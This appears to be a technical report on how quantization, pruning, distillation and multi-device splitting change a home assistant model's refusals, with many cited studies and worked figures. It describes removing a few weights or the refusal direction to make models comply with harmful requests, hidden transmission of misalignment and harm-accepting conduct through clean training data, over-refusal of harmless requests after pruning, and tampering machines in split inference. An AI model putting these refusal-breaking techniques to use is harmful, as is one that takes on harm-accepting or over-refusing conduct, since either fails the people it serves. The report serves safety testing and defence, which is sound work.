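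Honesty also needs its own test, because the main safety tests of the three repairs do not measure whether a model tells the truth about what it has done. An assistant that reports a door is locked when the lock has jammed misleads its owner without complying with any harmful request. The contrastive loss and Q-resafe could in principle help with honesty, because both draw on the reference model's answers to ordinary text or prompts. Q-realign has less scope to help, since its safety term only separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

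Those tests also use single requests, whereas a person may work up to a harmful request over several turns. The evidence on whether this makes quantization more dangerous is mixed. Xu and colleagues tested conversations that built up trust, switched context or used role-play. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral 7B lost none. The researchers describe this as an amplified form of the single-request pattern, but both losses were smaller than in their single-request test. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler text before a request did not consistently increase the losses, so length alone may matter little. A repair that works on single requests still needs testing on conversations.

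The effect of language is clearer. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, quantizing Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests by 4.6 percentage points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. For Qwen2.5 7B, the losses were 0.1, 6.8 and 9.1 points, so a test only in English would have shown almost no loss.

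The study's own repair, which kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, made Llama give safe answers far more often than the original did. In Korean, the original gave safe answers to 15.2% of harmful requests, the AWQ copy to 9.6% and the repaired copy to 66.1%. In Arabic, the shares were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. This is odd because the repair only mixes original weights with rounded ones, and neither the original nor the fully rounded model came close to those rates. Perhaps the remaining rounding errors happened to make refusal more likely, or something else in the setup differed. The change may well be an improvement in Korean, since the original refused so little, but a developer would have to check how often the repaired model also refuses harmless Korean requests.

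## Pruning and distillation

If quantization alone does not make the home assistant's model small enough to fit on the hub, a developer can first remove some of its weights (pruning) or train a smaller student model to imitate it (distillation), then quantize the result.

### Choosing what to remove

The simplest way to prune a model is to set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, on the assumption that they contribute little. This method relies on retraining to recover accuracy (Kinas, Ociepa et al., *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, 2026), which is very expensive for a large language model.

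*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, a method that needs no retraining. It runs sample text through the model and scores each weight as

|*w*| × ‖*x*‖,

where ‖*x*‖ is the overall size of the activations that the weight multiplies. Take the three weights from the rounding example, 0.12, −0.53 and 0.98, and suppose their inputs have sizes 10, 1 and 1. The scores are 1.2, 0.53 and 0.98. Pruning by size alone would remove the first weight, while Wanda would remove the second. Another method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, much as GPTQ does when rounding.

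These methods leave zeros scattered through the model, and a zero takes up as much memory as any other number unless the file format skips it. If half of a model's 16-bit weights are zero, a format could store only the nonzero weights plus one bit per position to mark where they belong, for an average of 9 bits per weight. Using the zeros to speed up the calculation usually takes special hardware or software.

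Structured pruning avoids this problem by removing whole neurons, attention heads or layers. One common score for a layer is

1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output.

A layer that barely changes the activations passing through it gets an importance score close to 0, so developers remove it first. But they usually calculate these scores on general text, and a layer that scores low there may still matter when someone makes a dangerous request.

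*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a November study of small models, found that removing layers greatly reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model family tested. The intact models refused 66% to 97% of these prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. Removing layers also damaged general ability, so these results do not show that refusals are especially fragile.

### Does refusal rest on few weights?

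In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 3% of the weights in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B are important for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. Removing those weights raised the share of harmful requests the models complied with from zero to more than 90%.

The researchers describe the effect on general ability as mild. Average accuracy on six tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact 7B model. Guessing would score about 37.5% on that mix of two-option and four-option questions, so a model at 50% has lost more than a third of the intact model's advantage over guessing.

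Later work suggests that the critical set is even smaller. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports reducing refusals about as much as Wei and colleagues did while changing about 2,600 times fewer weights. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites several studies that trace refusals to a few thousand neurons.

The evidence supports a narrow version of the hypothesis, that losing a few particular weights is enough to break refusals, but it does not show that keeping those weights is enough to preserve refusals. When Wei and colleagues froze two-thirds of the weights, starting with the most safety-critical, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples, the model complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when no weights were frozen. Similarly, the Q-resafe repair for quantized models worked well when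 it could update 60% of the weights but much less well when it could update only 20%.

The concentration may also result from ordinary training. In four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually disabled the neurons most involved in refusal while using preference optimization to train the rest of each model to refuse without them. Afterwards, disabling three times as many neurons as before had little effect on refusals. They designed the method to resist deliberate tampering, but it might also help models withstand ordinary pruning, which would be worth testing.

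### Pruning with refusals in mind

In November 2025, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), introduced Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. It builds on Probe Pruning, which chooses what to skip for each batch of prompts instead of removing the same weights for good. The newer method works in four steps:

1. It selects a few informative tokens from the batch and runs them a few layers ahead.
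2. It compares their activations with stored averages for harmful and harmless prompts.
3. If they look more like the harmful ones, it reserves room for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. A channel is one column of a weight matrix.
4. It fills the remaining room with the channels that score highest under Probe Pruning, then processes the full prompts.

At a pruning ratio of 0.3, the method keeps 70% of the channels in the affected parts of the model. If a batch looks harmful, it reserves part of that 70%, equal to 30% of all the channels in those parts, for the protected channels. The printed formula for the third step has the comparison backwards, so it would protect these channels when a prompt looked harmless. This is probably a misprint, since the paper describes protecting them when a prompt looks harmful.

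The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B on adversarial prompts. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama refused 57% of the time with the new method, 38% with Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. The 50% improvement the paper reports is relative to Probe Pruning and equals 19 percentage points. The relative gain for Gemma was only 13%.

The paper also measures how accurately the pruned models separate harmful from harmless prompts, with the unpruned model's accuracy set at 100%. Llama scored 74.1% with the protection and 62.4% without it, and Qwen scored 85.8% and 82.0%. The paper's text instead gives 57.5% for unprotected Llama, so the size of its gain is uncertain. The method saves more computation than memory because the device has to keep every channel available for later prompts.

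In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (April 2026), Si, Li and colleagues used pruning to change a model's behavior rather than shrink it. They compared each weight's Wanda score on the model's own unsafe answers with its score on safe answers, and removed weights that mattered much more to the unsafe ones. They pruned in small steps, recalculating the scores along the way, and stopped after removing about 3% of the weights. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Mistral 7B's refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

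Unsafe answers fell by about 22 points, from 22.8% to 1.2%, while refusals rose by 37.5 points, so roughly 16 points of the new refusals seem to have replaced answers that were not unsafe. The refusal rate on harmless requests doubled from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the model's score for helpful conversation fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of ten. Needless refusals rose less in the larger Mistral Small, from 16.3% to 24.3%, while its unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.8%.

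| Rule for choosing what to remove | Amount removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Wei and colleagues) | 10% of Llama 2 7B | Weaker refusals; general accuracy below 50% |
| Weights least relevant to refusal (Wei and colleagues) | Various shares of Llama 2 7B | Slightly better resistance to jailbreaks |
| Lowest-scoring channels (Patel and colleagues) | 30% of channels in parts of Llama 2 7B | 38% refused |
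| The same, with some channels protected (Patel and colleagues) | 30% of channels in parts of Llama 2 7B | 57% refused |
| Weights tied to unsafe answers, in steps (Si and colleagues) | 3% of Mistral 7B | Refusals up from 55.7% to 93.2% |
| Weights tied to unsafe answers, all at once (Si and colleagues) | 3% of Mistral 7B | Unsafe answers down to 11.2%; conversation score down to 2.70 |

The selection rule can therefore determine whether pruning weakens or strengthens refusals, and the share of weights removed is a poor predictor by itself. In a closer comparison, *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) changed SparseGPT's objective to reduce bias but kept the same pattern of removed weights, and unsafe answers became less common in all three model families tested. The rule does not guarantee that a model refuses the right requests, so a developer who chooses weights by their effect on harmful prompts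 also has to test harmless ones.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The student in distillation may be an untrained model, a pruned copy of the teacher or a finished model that already refuses harmful requests. A common training loss combines two goals:

*L* = (1 − α) × [−log *q*(*y*)] + α × KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, and *y* is the token that comes next in the training example. The first term rewards the student for predicting *y*, and the second for matching the teacher's whole distribution. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

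Suppose someone says "I'm off to bed" and the example answer begins with "lock". The teacher gives "lock" a probability of 0.7 and "ask" 0.3, while the student gives each 0.5. The first term is 0.693 and the KL divergence is 0.082, so with α at 0.5 the loss is 0.388. The loss is lowest when the student gives "lock" a probability of 0.85, halfway between the teacher's 0.7 and the example's 1, so even a perfectly trained student would not copy the teacher's probabilities here.

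Before comparing the two sets of probabilities, developers often divide the scores behind them by a temperature above 1, which makes less likely tokens count for more. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.6 and 0.4. A simpler form of distillation trains the student on text generated by the teacher, without using the probabilities.

A student model can gain accuracy without behaving much like its teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 small models on images, sound and text. Students of a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability often gained more accuracy than students of a real one. When students came to resemble a real teacher, their agreement with it rose more on its mistakes than on its correct answers.

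Part of that imbalance may arise because agreement has far more room to rise on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. If two separately trained models already agree on 95% of the questions the teacher gets right, distillation can raise agreement on those questions by at most 5 percentage points. The models were also much smaller than a home assistant's. Still, a student that picks up its teacher's errors is a reason to examine the teacher closely.

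### Losing refusals on harmless data

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether student models keep the refusals they start with. It used three pairs of finished models: Llama 3.1 8B teaching Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B teaching Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B teaching Qwen2.5 3B. The students trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with α set to 0.5.

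The researchers trained one version of each student with the chat template, the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and another on the same content as plain text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the students complied with. SORRY-Bench, like HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests. All these tests used the chat template.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After training on plain text | After training with chat template |
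|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The teacher did not necessarily cause the rise in compliance. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma student on the same examples with the chat template but no teacher, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2%, slightly higher than with distillation. For Llama on HarmBench, however, compliance was 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

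To test whether the teacher's or the student's template mattered, the researchers gave the two models different templates. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the loss, but their results fit that claim poorly.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 19.2 | 29.8 |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9 | 11.4 |
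| Chat | Plain | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4 | 39.8 |

The large losses occur only when the teacher's and student's templates match. Both mixed rows are close to the original models' rates of 16.0% and 12.2%. If the student's template were the main cause, the third row should show large losses too. For Gemma, switching the student to chat adds 16.8 points when averaged over the two teacher templates, and switching the teacher adds 15.4 when averaged over the two student templates.

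A student's refusals may survive because it learns less overall when its teacher sees the text in a different format. Measuring how much the mixed students improved at ordinary tasks would test this. Plain-text training also brought smaller gains, raising Gemma's score on ordinary instructions from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 with the chat template.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on plain text and deploying with the chat template. But an app on a phone or home hub might send a local model plain text by mistake, and the protection is weaker in that format. On plain-text requests, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 34.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 17.8% for the original model and 27.6% for the student trained with chat markers. Developers who follow the suggestion should test both formats and make sure apps cannot bypass the template.

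Chat-template distillation also changed the models' refusal direction, whose cosine similarity to the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75. In the quantized models, it had stayed above 0.97 even when refusals collapsed. Plain-text students kept similarities of 0.97 or more, but this did not guarantee that they would keep refusing either. Llama's similarity was 0.97, and its compliance on HarmBench still more than doubled.

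### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering the teacher's outputs for harmful content may not stop a student from picking up unwanted traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation from its outputs, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning, also produced the hidden panda preference in the quantization experiments.

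The effect extended beyond animal preferences to misalignment. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, then had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

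Transmission was reliable only when teacher and student began as the same model, or as closely matched ones. The researchers prove a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. With a squared-error loss, the student's first training step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the inner product of that step with Δ is

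Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it. A student with a different starting point has no such guarantee.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, mainly with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the effect depended on the size of the adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. A Qwen student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

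Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, so calling it an "artifact" is too strong for neural networks in general. But Nief and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it affects every distilled language model. Their result also makes testing harder, because an evaluator who uses a different system prompt from the finished product could miss a trait that users would see.

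### Conduct learned from correct answers

A teacher's conduct can also transfer to students built on other models. In *Imprinting* (October 2026), Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm and another to avoid it, using 22 scenarios in which an agent could do either. Both copies then answered science and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

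ManagerBench tested the students on choices between an assigned goal and avoiding harm to people. Qwen2.5 7B avoided the harmful action 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 points. For IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the gap was 23.5 points. Teachers built from Mistral Small had a weaker effect, and almost none on Granite.

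A refusal test would not have revealed the problem. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with about as many HarmBench requests as a student of the unmodified teacher (20.5% against 21.0%) and with fewer SORRY-Bench requests (42.1% against 48.9%). A home assistant could likewise decline every dangerous question while readily putting people at risk to finish its tasks.

Cloud and colleagues found little transmission between different models, and the type of training data may explain why it happened here. A list of numbers has no obvious connection to owls, while a written solution contains choices of wording and emphasis that other models can learn from. Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, which made up about 2% of the text. Leaving these out of training cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5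 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions reduced it little or not at all. When another model rewrote the answers, a gap remained in every combination tested.

Later preference optimization on general safety data helped but did not erase the difference. Granite then avoided harm 65.5% of the time if its teacher had been harm-accepting and 72.5% if its teacher had been unmodified. Both rates were far above the 44.7% that the unmodified teacher's student had scored before this training. But the students also became more reluctant to act when only property was at risk. Supervised fine-tuning on matching prompts instead reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students tested.

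Tang and Yen trained their teachers to differ, so two ordinary teachers would probably produce a smaller gap. Even so, a developer should know which model wrote the training data and how that model behaves when its goals conflict with people's safety.

### An edited model and a new one

Pruning removes weights from a trained reference model and keeps the rest, though some methods adjust them, so it makes sense to check which of the reference model's decisions the pruned copy no longer makes. Because distillation trains another model, it is less clear what to compare the student with. The Gemma student could be compared with its teacher or with itself before distillation, but neither comparison would show whether its behavior is acceptable. To determine that, the developer has to test the student against the policy.

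Developers often combine pruning and distillation. Kinas and colleagues pruned a Polish language model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion parameters by removing some layers and narrowing others, then distilled the original into the pruned copy. Afterward, they applied supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning rather than relying on the earlier alignment to survive. The smaller model kept about 90% of the original's performance and ran up to 50% faster.

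The choice of data for this recovery stage can matter as much as the pruning. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Recovery training that included safety examples reproduced both tendencies in the pruned copy. Training without those examples produced a copy that refused only 6% of harmless prompts but just 50% of unsafe ones. Neither copy separates safe from unsafe requests well enough to control a front-door lock.

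## Splitting one model across several devices

Quantization, pruning and distillation make a model smaller by changing it. If the home assistant's model is too large for the hub, the developer can instead split it across several machines without changing any weights. This looks like the safest choice for alignment, because the machines together hold exactly the model the developer tested.

### Splits between layers and within them

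In a layer split, also called pipeline parallelism, each machine holds several consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next machine. In a split within layers, called tensor parallelism, every machine holds a slice of each large weight matrix, and the machines work on the same layer at the same time.

An engineer can slice a matrix by column or by row. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 2 and 3 and computes two outputs:

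2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23

2 × 1 + 3 × 6 = 20

In a column split, one machine computes the 23 and another the 20. In a row split, one machine multiplies the 2 and gets 8 and 2, while the other multiplies the 3 and gets 15 and 18. The machines then add these partial results to get 23 and 20.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that serving software often splits one weight matrix by columns and the next by rows. The devices then have to exchange and add their partial results twice per layer, or 64 times per token in a 32-layer model. If each exchange took 5 milliseconds over home Wi-Fi, the exchanges alone would take about a third of a second per token.

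*EdgeShard* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports speeds of up to 600 GB a second for links inside a data centre, compared with at most 0.125 GB a second between edge devices. Systems for homes and other edge networks therefore mostly split models by layer.

### One token through three machines

Macario, Seferoglu and Koyuncu (2025), in *Model-Distributed Inference for Large Language Models at the Edge*, built a layer-splitting system called MDI-LLM. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, on three small Nvidia boards. If the boards were the hub, a desktop computer and a laptop, each token would make one lap:

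1. The hub turns the latest token into 2,048 numbers and runs them through layers 1 to 6.
2. The hub sends the resulting activations to the desktop, which runs layers 7 to 14.
3. The desktop sends its activations to the laptop, which runs layers 15 to 22.
4. The laptop sends its activations back to the hub. The hub applies the output layer, which gives a score to each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and picks the next token.

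Each machine keeps the key-value cache for its own layers, so each lap after the first carries activations for only one token, about 8 KB at 32 bits per number. The first lap carries activations for the whole prompt.

TinyLlama's weights took up 4.6 GB in this test, and one 8 GB board could not hold them along with the other software. The model used 4.57 GB per board when split over two boards and 3.26 GB per board when split over three. Total memory use rose slightly, from 9.14 to 9.78 GB, because every board runs its own copy of the supporting software.

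MDI-LLM also lets the hub start on a second text while the desktop works on the first. With a smaller model that fit on one board, three boards generated three texts faster than one board did. A household with a single request would not benefit, because only one machine can work on a given token at a time.

### Choosing which machine gets which layers

Macario and colleagues gave the three boards similar shares. EdgeShard handles unequal machines by first timing every layer on every device and recording the available memory and the speed of each link. It then calculates *T*(*i*, *j*), the shortest time in which the network can finish the first *i* layers if layer *i* runs on device *j*:

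*T*(*i*, *j*) = min over *k* of [*T*(*i* − 1, *k*) + time for layer *i* on device *j* + time to send activations from *k* to *j*].

The sending time is zero when *k* and *j* are the same device. For the last layer, the software adds the time to return the new token to the starting device. It then picks the smallest total and traces back through the choices that produced it to find which device should run each layer. The first layer always stays on the device that received the request, so the raw text does not have to leave that device.

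Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested this on 14 edge devices and one server, with a slow link (1 megabit per second) between the starting device and the server. The table gives milliseconds per token for models at 32-bit precision.

| Model | One edge device | Best split between that device and the server | EdgeShard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 140 | 140 (all layers stayed on the device) | 76 |
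| Llama 2 13B | Out of memory | 243 | 173 |
| Llama 2 70B | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3,086 |

EdgeShard's advantage on the 7B model depended on the slow link. When the link carried more than 10 megabits a second, EdgeShard used the same two-machine split as the method in the middle column. At the 70B model's speed, a 20-token reply would take about a minute.

Both evaluations measured resources and speed. Neither compared the split model's answers with those of the whole model.

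### The argument that splitting changes nothing

A developer could defend leaving out that comparison with a short argument:

1. A model is a chain of layers, and a split leaves the same layers in the same order.
2. Each machine computes its part exactly as a single machine would.
3. The split model therefore produces the same output, so it refuses the same requests.

The first premise holds. If *f*, *g* and *h* are the parts on the hub, the desktop and the laptop, the split model computes *h*(*g*(*f*(*x*))), just as a single machine would. A split within layers is also mathematically equivalent, since the partial sums add up to the full sum. Whether the second premise holds depends on the machines, the links between them and the people who run them.

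### The order of additions

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the way additions are grouped can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time a 4 is added. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because the exact answer, 1008, rounds up.

A row split regroups additions in this way because each machine adds up its own share before the machines combine their results.

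| Kind of split | What the machines exchange | Does it change the order of additions? |
|---|---|---|
| By layer | Activations, at each cut | No |
| Within layers, by column | Finished outputs | No |
| Within layers, by row | Partial sums | Yes |

Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME24, using one, two, four and eight graphics cards. The outputs differed across all four settings, and accuracy varied by more than 4%, which is little more than one problem.

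Their remedy is to group the additions the same way every time. If software always computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), the rounding is the same whether one machine does all the additions or two machines take a pair each. Applying this pattern within and between graphics cards made the results identical to the last bit, however many cards shared the work.

Splitting a model by layers keeps each sum on one machine, but that machine may still vary the order in which it adds the numbers. According to *LLM-42* (2026), serving software groups additions differently depending on how many requests it processes together. A server that runs the middle layers for a whole apartment block could therefore produce different rounding errors for the same request at busy and quiet times.

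### Different chips

The machines in a home are rarely alike, and chips differ in how they group and round additions. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three Nvidia graphics cards, the A100, L40S and H100. Each model ran whole on a single card, so the differences in output came from the hardware and its software, not from splitting the model.

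The table shows how often greedy decoding produced different text on at least one pair of cards, across twelve combinations of model and test.

| Arithmetic | Problems with different text |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 31% to 100% |
| 32 bits, with most weights stored at 16 | 0% to 0.51% |
| 32 bits, with a fixed order of additions in most of the model | 0% in eleven combinations, 0.08% in the other |

An earlier study, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), found the same pattern when the type and number of graphics cards changed. Results were almost perfectly reproducible at 32 bits but unstable in the 16-bit format BF16.

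Cooper and colleagues explain the flips by comparing the top token's lead in score over the runner-up with how much that lead changes between cards. With 16-bit arithmetic, the lead typically changed by 0.063. About 1% of tokens had a lead below 0.1, which corresponds to a probability split no wider than 52.5% to 47.5% if no other token is likely.

With typical values, the formula gives a chance of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% that any one token flips. The chance of at least one flip is then between 4% and 10% for a 20-token command, and at least 85% for a 1,000-token answer. These are probably overestimates for a home assistant, since the formula tended to predict too many flips and the tests used long mathematics and science answers. Commands in a fixed format should have fewer tokens where the top candidates are nearly tied.

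The same problem arises when a model runs entirely on a phone but the developer tested it on a data-centre card. When the layers are split across devices, a single answer also passes through several kinds of chip, and the chip that runs a given layer can change.

### What tests of refusal exist

No study appears to have compared a model's refusals before and after splitting it across devices. The closest evidence is about batching, where one machine processes several requests together. Batching may change how the machine groups the numbers it adds.

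In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring suggested that batching changed 0.51% of results on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary ones. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals.

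In a larger comparison of 15 models, safety results changed about as often as ordinary ones. The share of results that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across the models. There were 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose results had changed before. With standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with software that keeps the order of additions fixed. This is strong evidence that regrouped additions can reverse a refusal, and row splits regroup additions too. The low rate may not hold on a home network, which might combine a row split with several kinds of chip.

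*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) compares text from only two ways of running a split model, generating either one token per network round trip or several. Under greedy decoding, the text was identical on all four test prompts, but the scores behind it differed by as much as 29 points in Mistral 7B. Cunningham attributes this to rounding, which seems unlikely given how small the typical change between chips was. A fault in calculating or recording the scores is a better explanation. If the scores really differed that much, random sampling would produce different text.

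The developer could test this directly without much difficulty by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to the whole model and the split one, repeating each to measure ordinary variation. The prompts have to match exactly. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, and tests that ran past midnight showed differences in up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched.

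### When the parts are no longer the same

Rounding order leaves the weights intact. Some practical choices change what a machine computes far more.

A machine with little memory might store its layers at 4 bits while the others use 16. Only those layers then face the risks of quantization, so it could matter which layers that machine holds. In the cache experiments by Xu and colleagues, protecting the first two layers of Qwen2.5 7B prevented nearly all the loss of refusals. Compressing the opening layers to fit a small hub might therefore be worse than compressing later ones on the laptop, although the cache results do not show that the same holds for weights.

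Slow links also give developers a reason to compress the activations they send. Cunningham kept the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on a local machine and put the other 28 on a rented server. Each new token required sending only 8 KB in each direction, and network delay took up 77 of the 120 milliseconds per token, so smaller messages would have saved little time. Compression would help more with prompts on slow links, because the activations for 100 tokens are about 800 KB and take about 6.5 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second.

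Sending activations at 8 bits instead of 16 would halve that time, but the server would work on rounded inputs. Cunningham mentions this option without testing it. Rounding only at the cuts probably has a milder effect than rounding activations in every layer, but the developer should still treat the result as a new variant.

Updates can cause a less visible mismatch. Suppose the developer releases a new version of the model while the laptop is switched off. The hub and the desktop install it, but the laptop returns with the old layers, so the three machines now run an untested mixture of versions. The activations still have the right size, so the software may report no error. In MDI-LLM, the starting machine assigns all the parts, which makes this less likely. As a general safeguard, the hub can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of each machine's weights with the developer's list and run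 the model only if they all match.

### Missing and dishonest machines

A model split by layers can run only when all its machines are available. If each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, three are available together 97% of the time and twelve only 89%. When a machine goes offline, its part of the key-value cache is lost, and a replacement has to process the conversation again.

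A complete stop is inconvenient but easy to notice. The software should never skip the missing layers to keep the assistant running, because this effectively prunes them, which can weaken refusals. It could switch to a simpler model, but then the developer must test that model's behavior separately.

Tampering by one of the machines is harder to notice. Cunningham's design assumes that the remote server runs its layers correctly, and the paper acknowledges that a malicious server could return corrupted activations. Since removing the refusal direction from a model's activations makes it comply with harmful requests, whoever controls the middle layers could in principle weaken refusals without altering the hub. MDI-LLM would not detect this. Each of its messages includes its length, which guards against truncated data but not altered data.

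Cunningham names two defences, verifiable computing, in which a machine supplies a mathematical proof that it did the work correctly, and redundant execution, in which another machine repeats it. The paper gives neither a cost nor a detection rate for them. For random spot checks, simple probability gives an estimate. If a trusted machine repeats a share *s* of requests and the dishonest one cheats on *k* of them, the chance of catching it at least once is

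1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

Repeating 5% of requests adds about 5% to the computing work and has a 92% chance of catching a machine that cheats 50 times. If the machine cheats only once, on a request to unlock the door, the chance is 5%. It would make more sense to repeat every request that leads to an unlock command, before the lock acts, and to sample the rest.

These figures depend on the checker recognising every altered result. Honest machines with different chips also produce slightly different results, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker could try to stay within them. Fixing the order of additions would help, because honest results could then match exactly. Cooper and colleagues' method achieves this for the largest calculations on three kinds of graphics card, but not yet for attention. They also describe Hawkeye, which imitates a graphics card's rounding on an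 ordinary processor, but at about a tenth of the speed.

Another option is to run the remote layers inside protected hardware that shields a calculation from the machine's owner. Cunningham estimates that this makes a model two to three times slower. It also requires suitable chips, which an old laptop may not have.

### Where checks can read the conversation

In the three-machine example, only the hub has the text, because it converts the prompt into tokens and picks each new token. Even the hub may lack part of a conversation that moves between devices. If someone starts talking in the hallway and continues on a phone, the phone could take over the hub's layers and their cache without the earlier transcript, so no machine would hold the whole conversation in readable form.

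This limits where a guard model can work. A guard that reads text has to run on the machine that handles the text, which is often the one with the least memory to spare. Moving the guard to the desktop means sending the text there too. A company that runs only the middle layers cannot scan requests for abuse the way it could if it ran the whole model.

Linear classifiers like those in Q-realign could check the activations instead. But an error rate of even a few per cent is high for a door lock, and whoever runs the machine could switch the classifier off. For physical actions, the best place for a check is between the model's output and the lock, where the full command is readable and the hub can identify the speaker.

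The other machines hold no readable text, but this also protects the household less than it seems to, because activations can reveal much of what a user wrote. Keeping more layers on the user's own device reduces the exposure, and in Cunningham's system each extra layer added only about 3 milliseconds per token. Adding noise to the activations is riskier for the model's behaviour. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that noise strong enough to hide the text usually also makes the remaining layers produce incoherent answers.

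### Trusted layers and replacement layers

*Joint Partitioning and Placement of Foundation Models for Real-Time Edge AI* (Djuhera, Koch and Binotto, 2025) proposes a controller that moves layers between machines while the model is in use. It can act when delays exceed 150 milliseconds, a processor is more than 85% busy or a link becomes too slow, but at most once every 30 seconds. Layers that handle private data may run only on machines from a trusted list.

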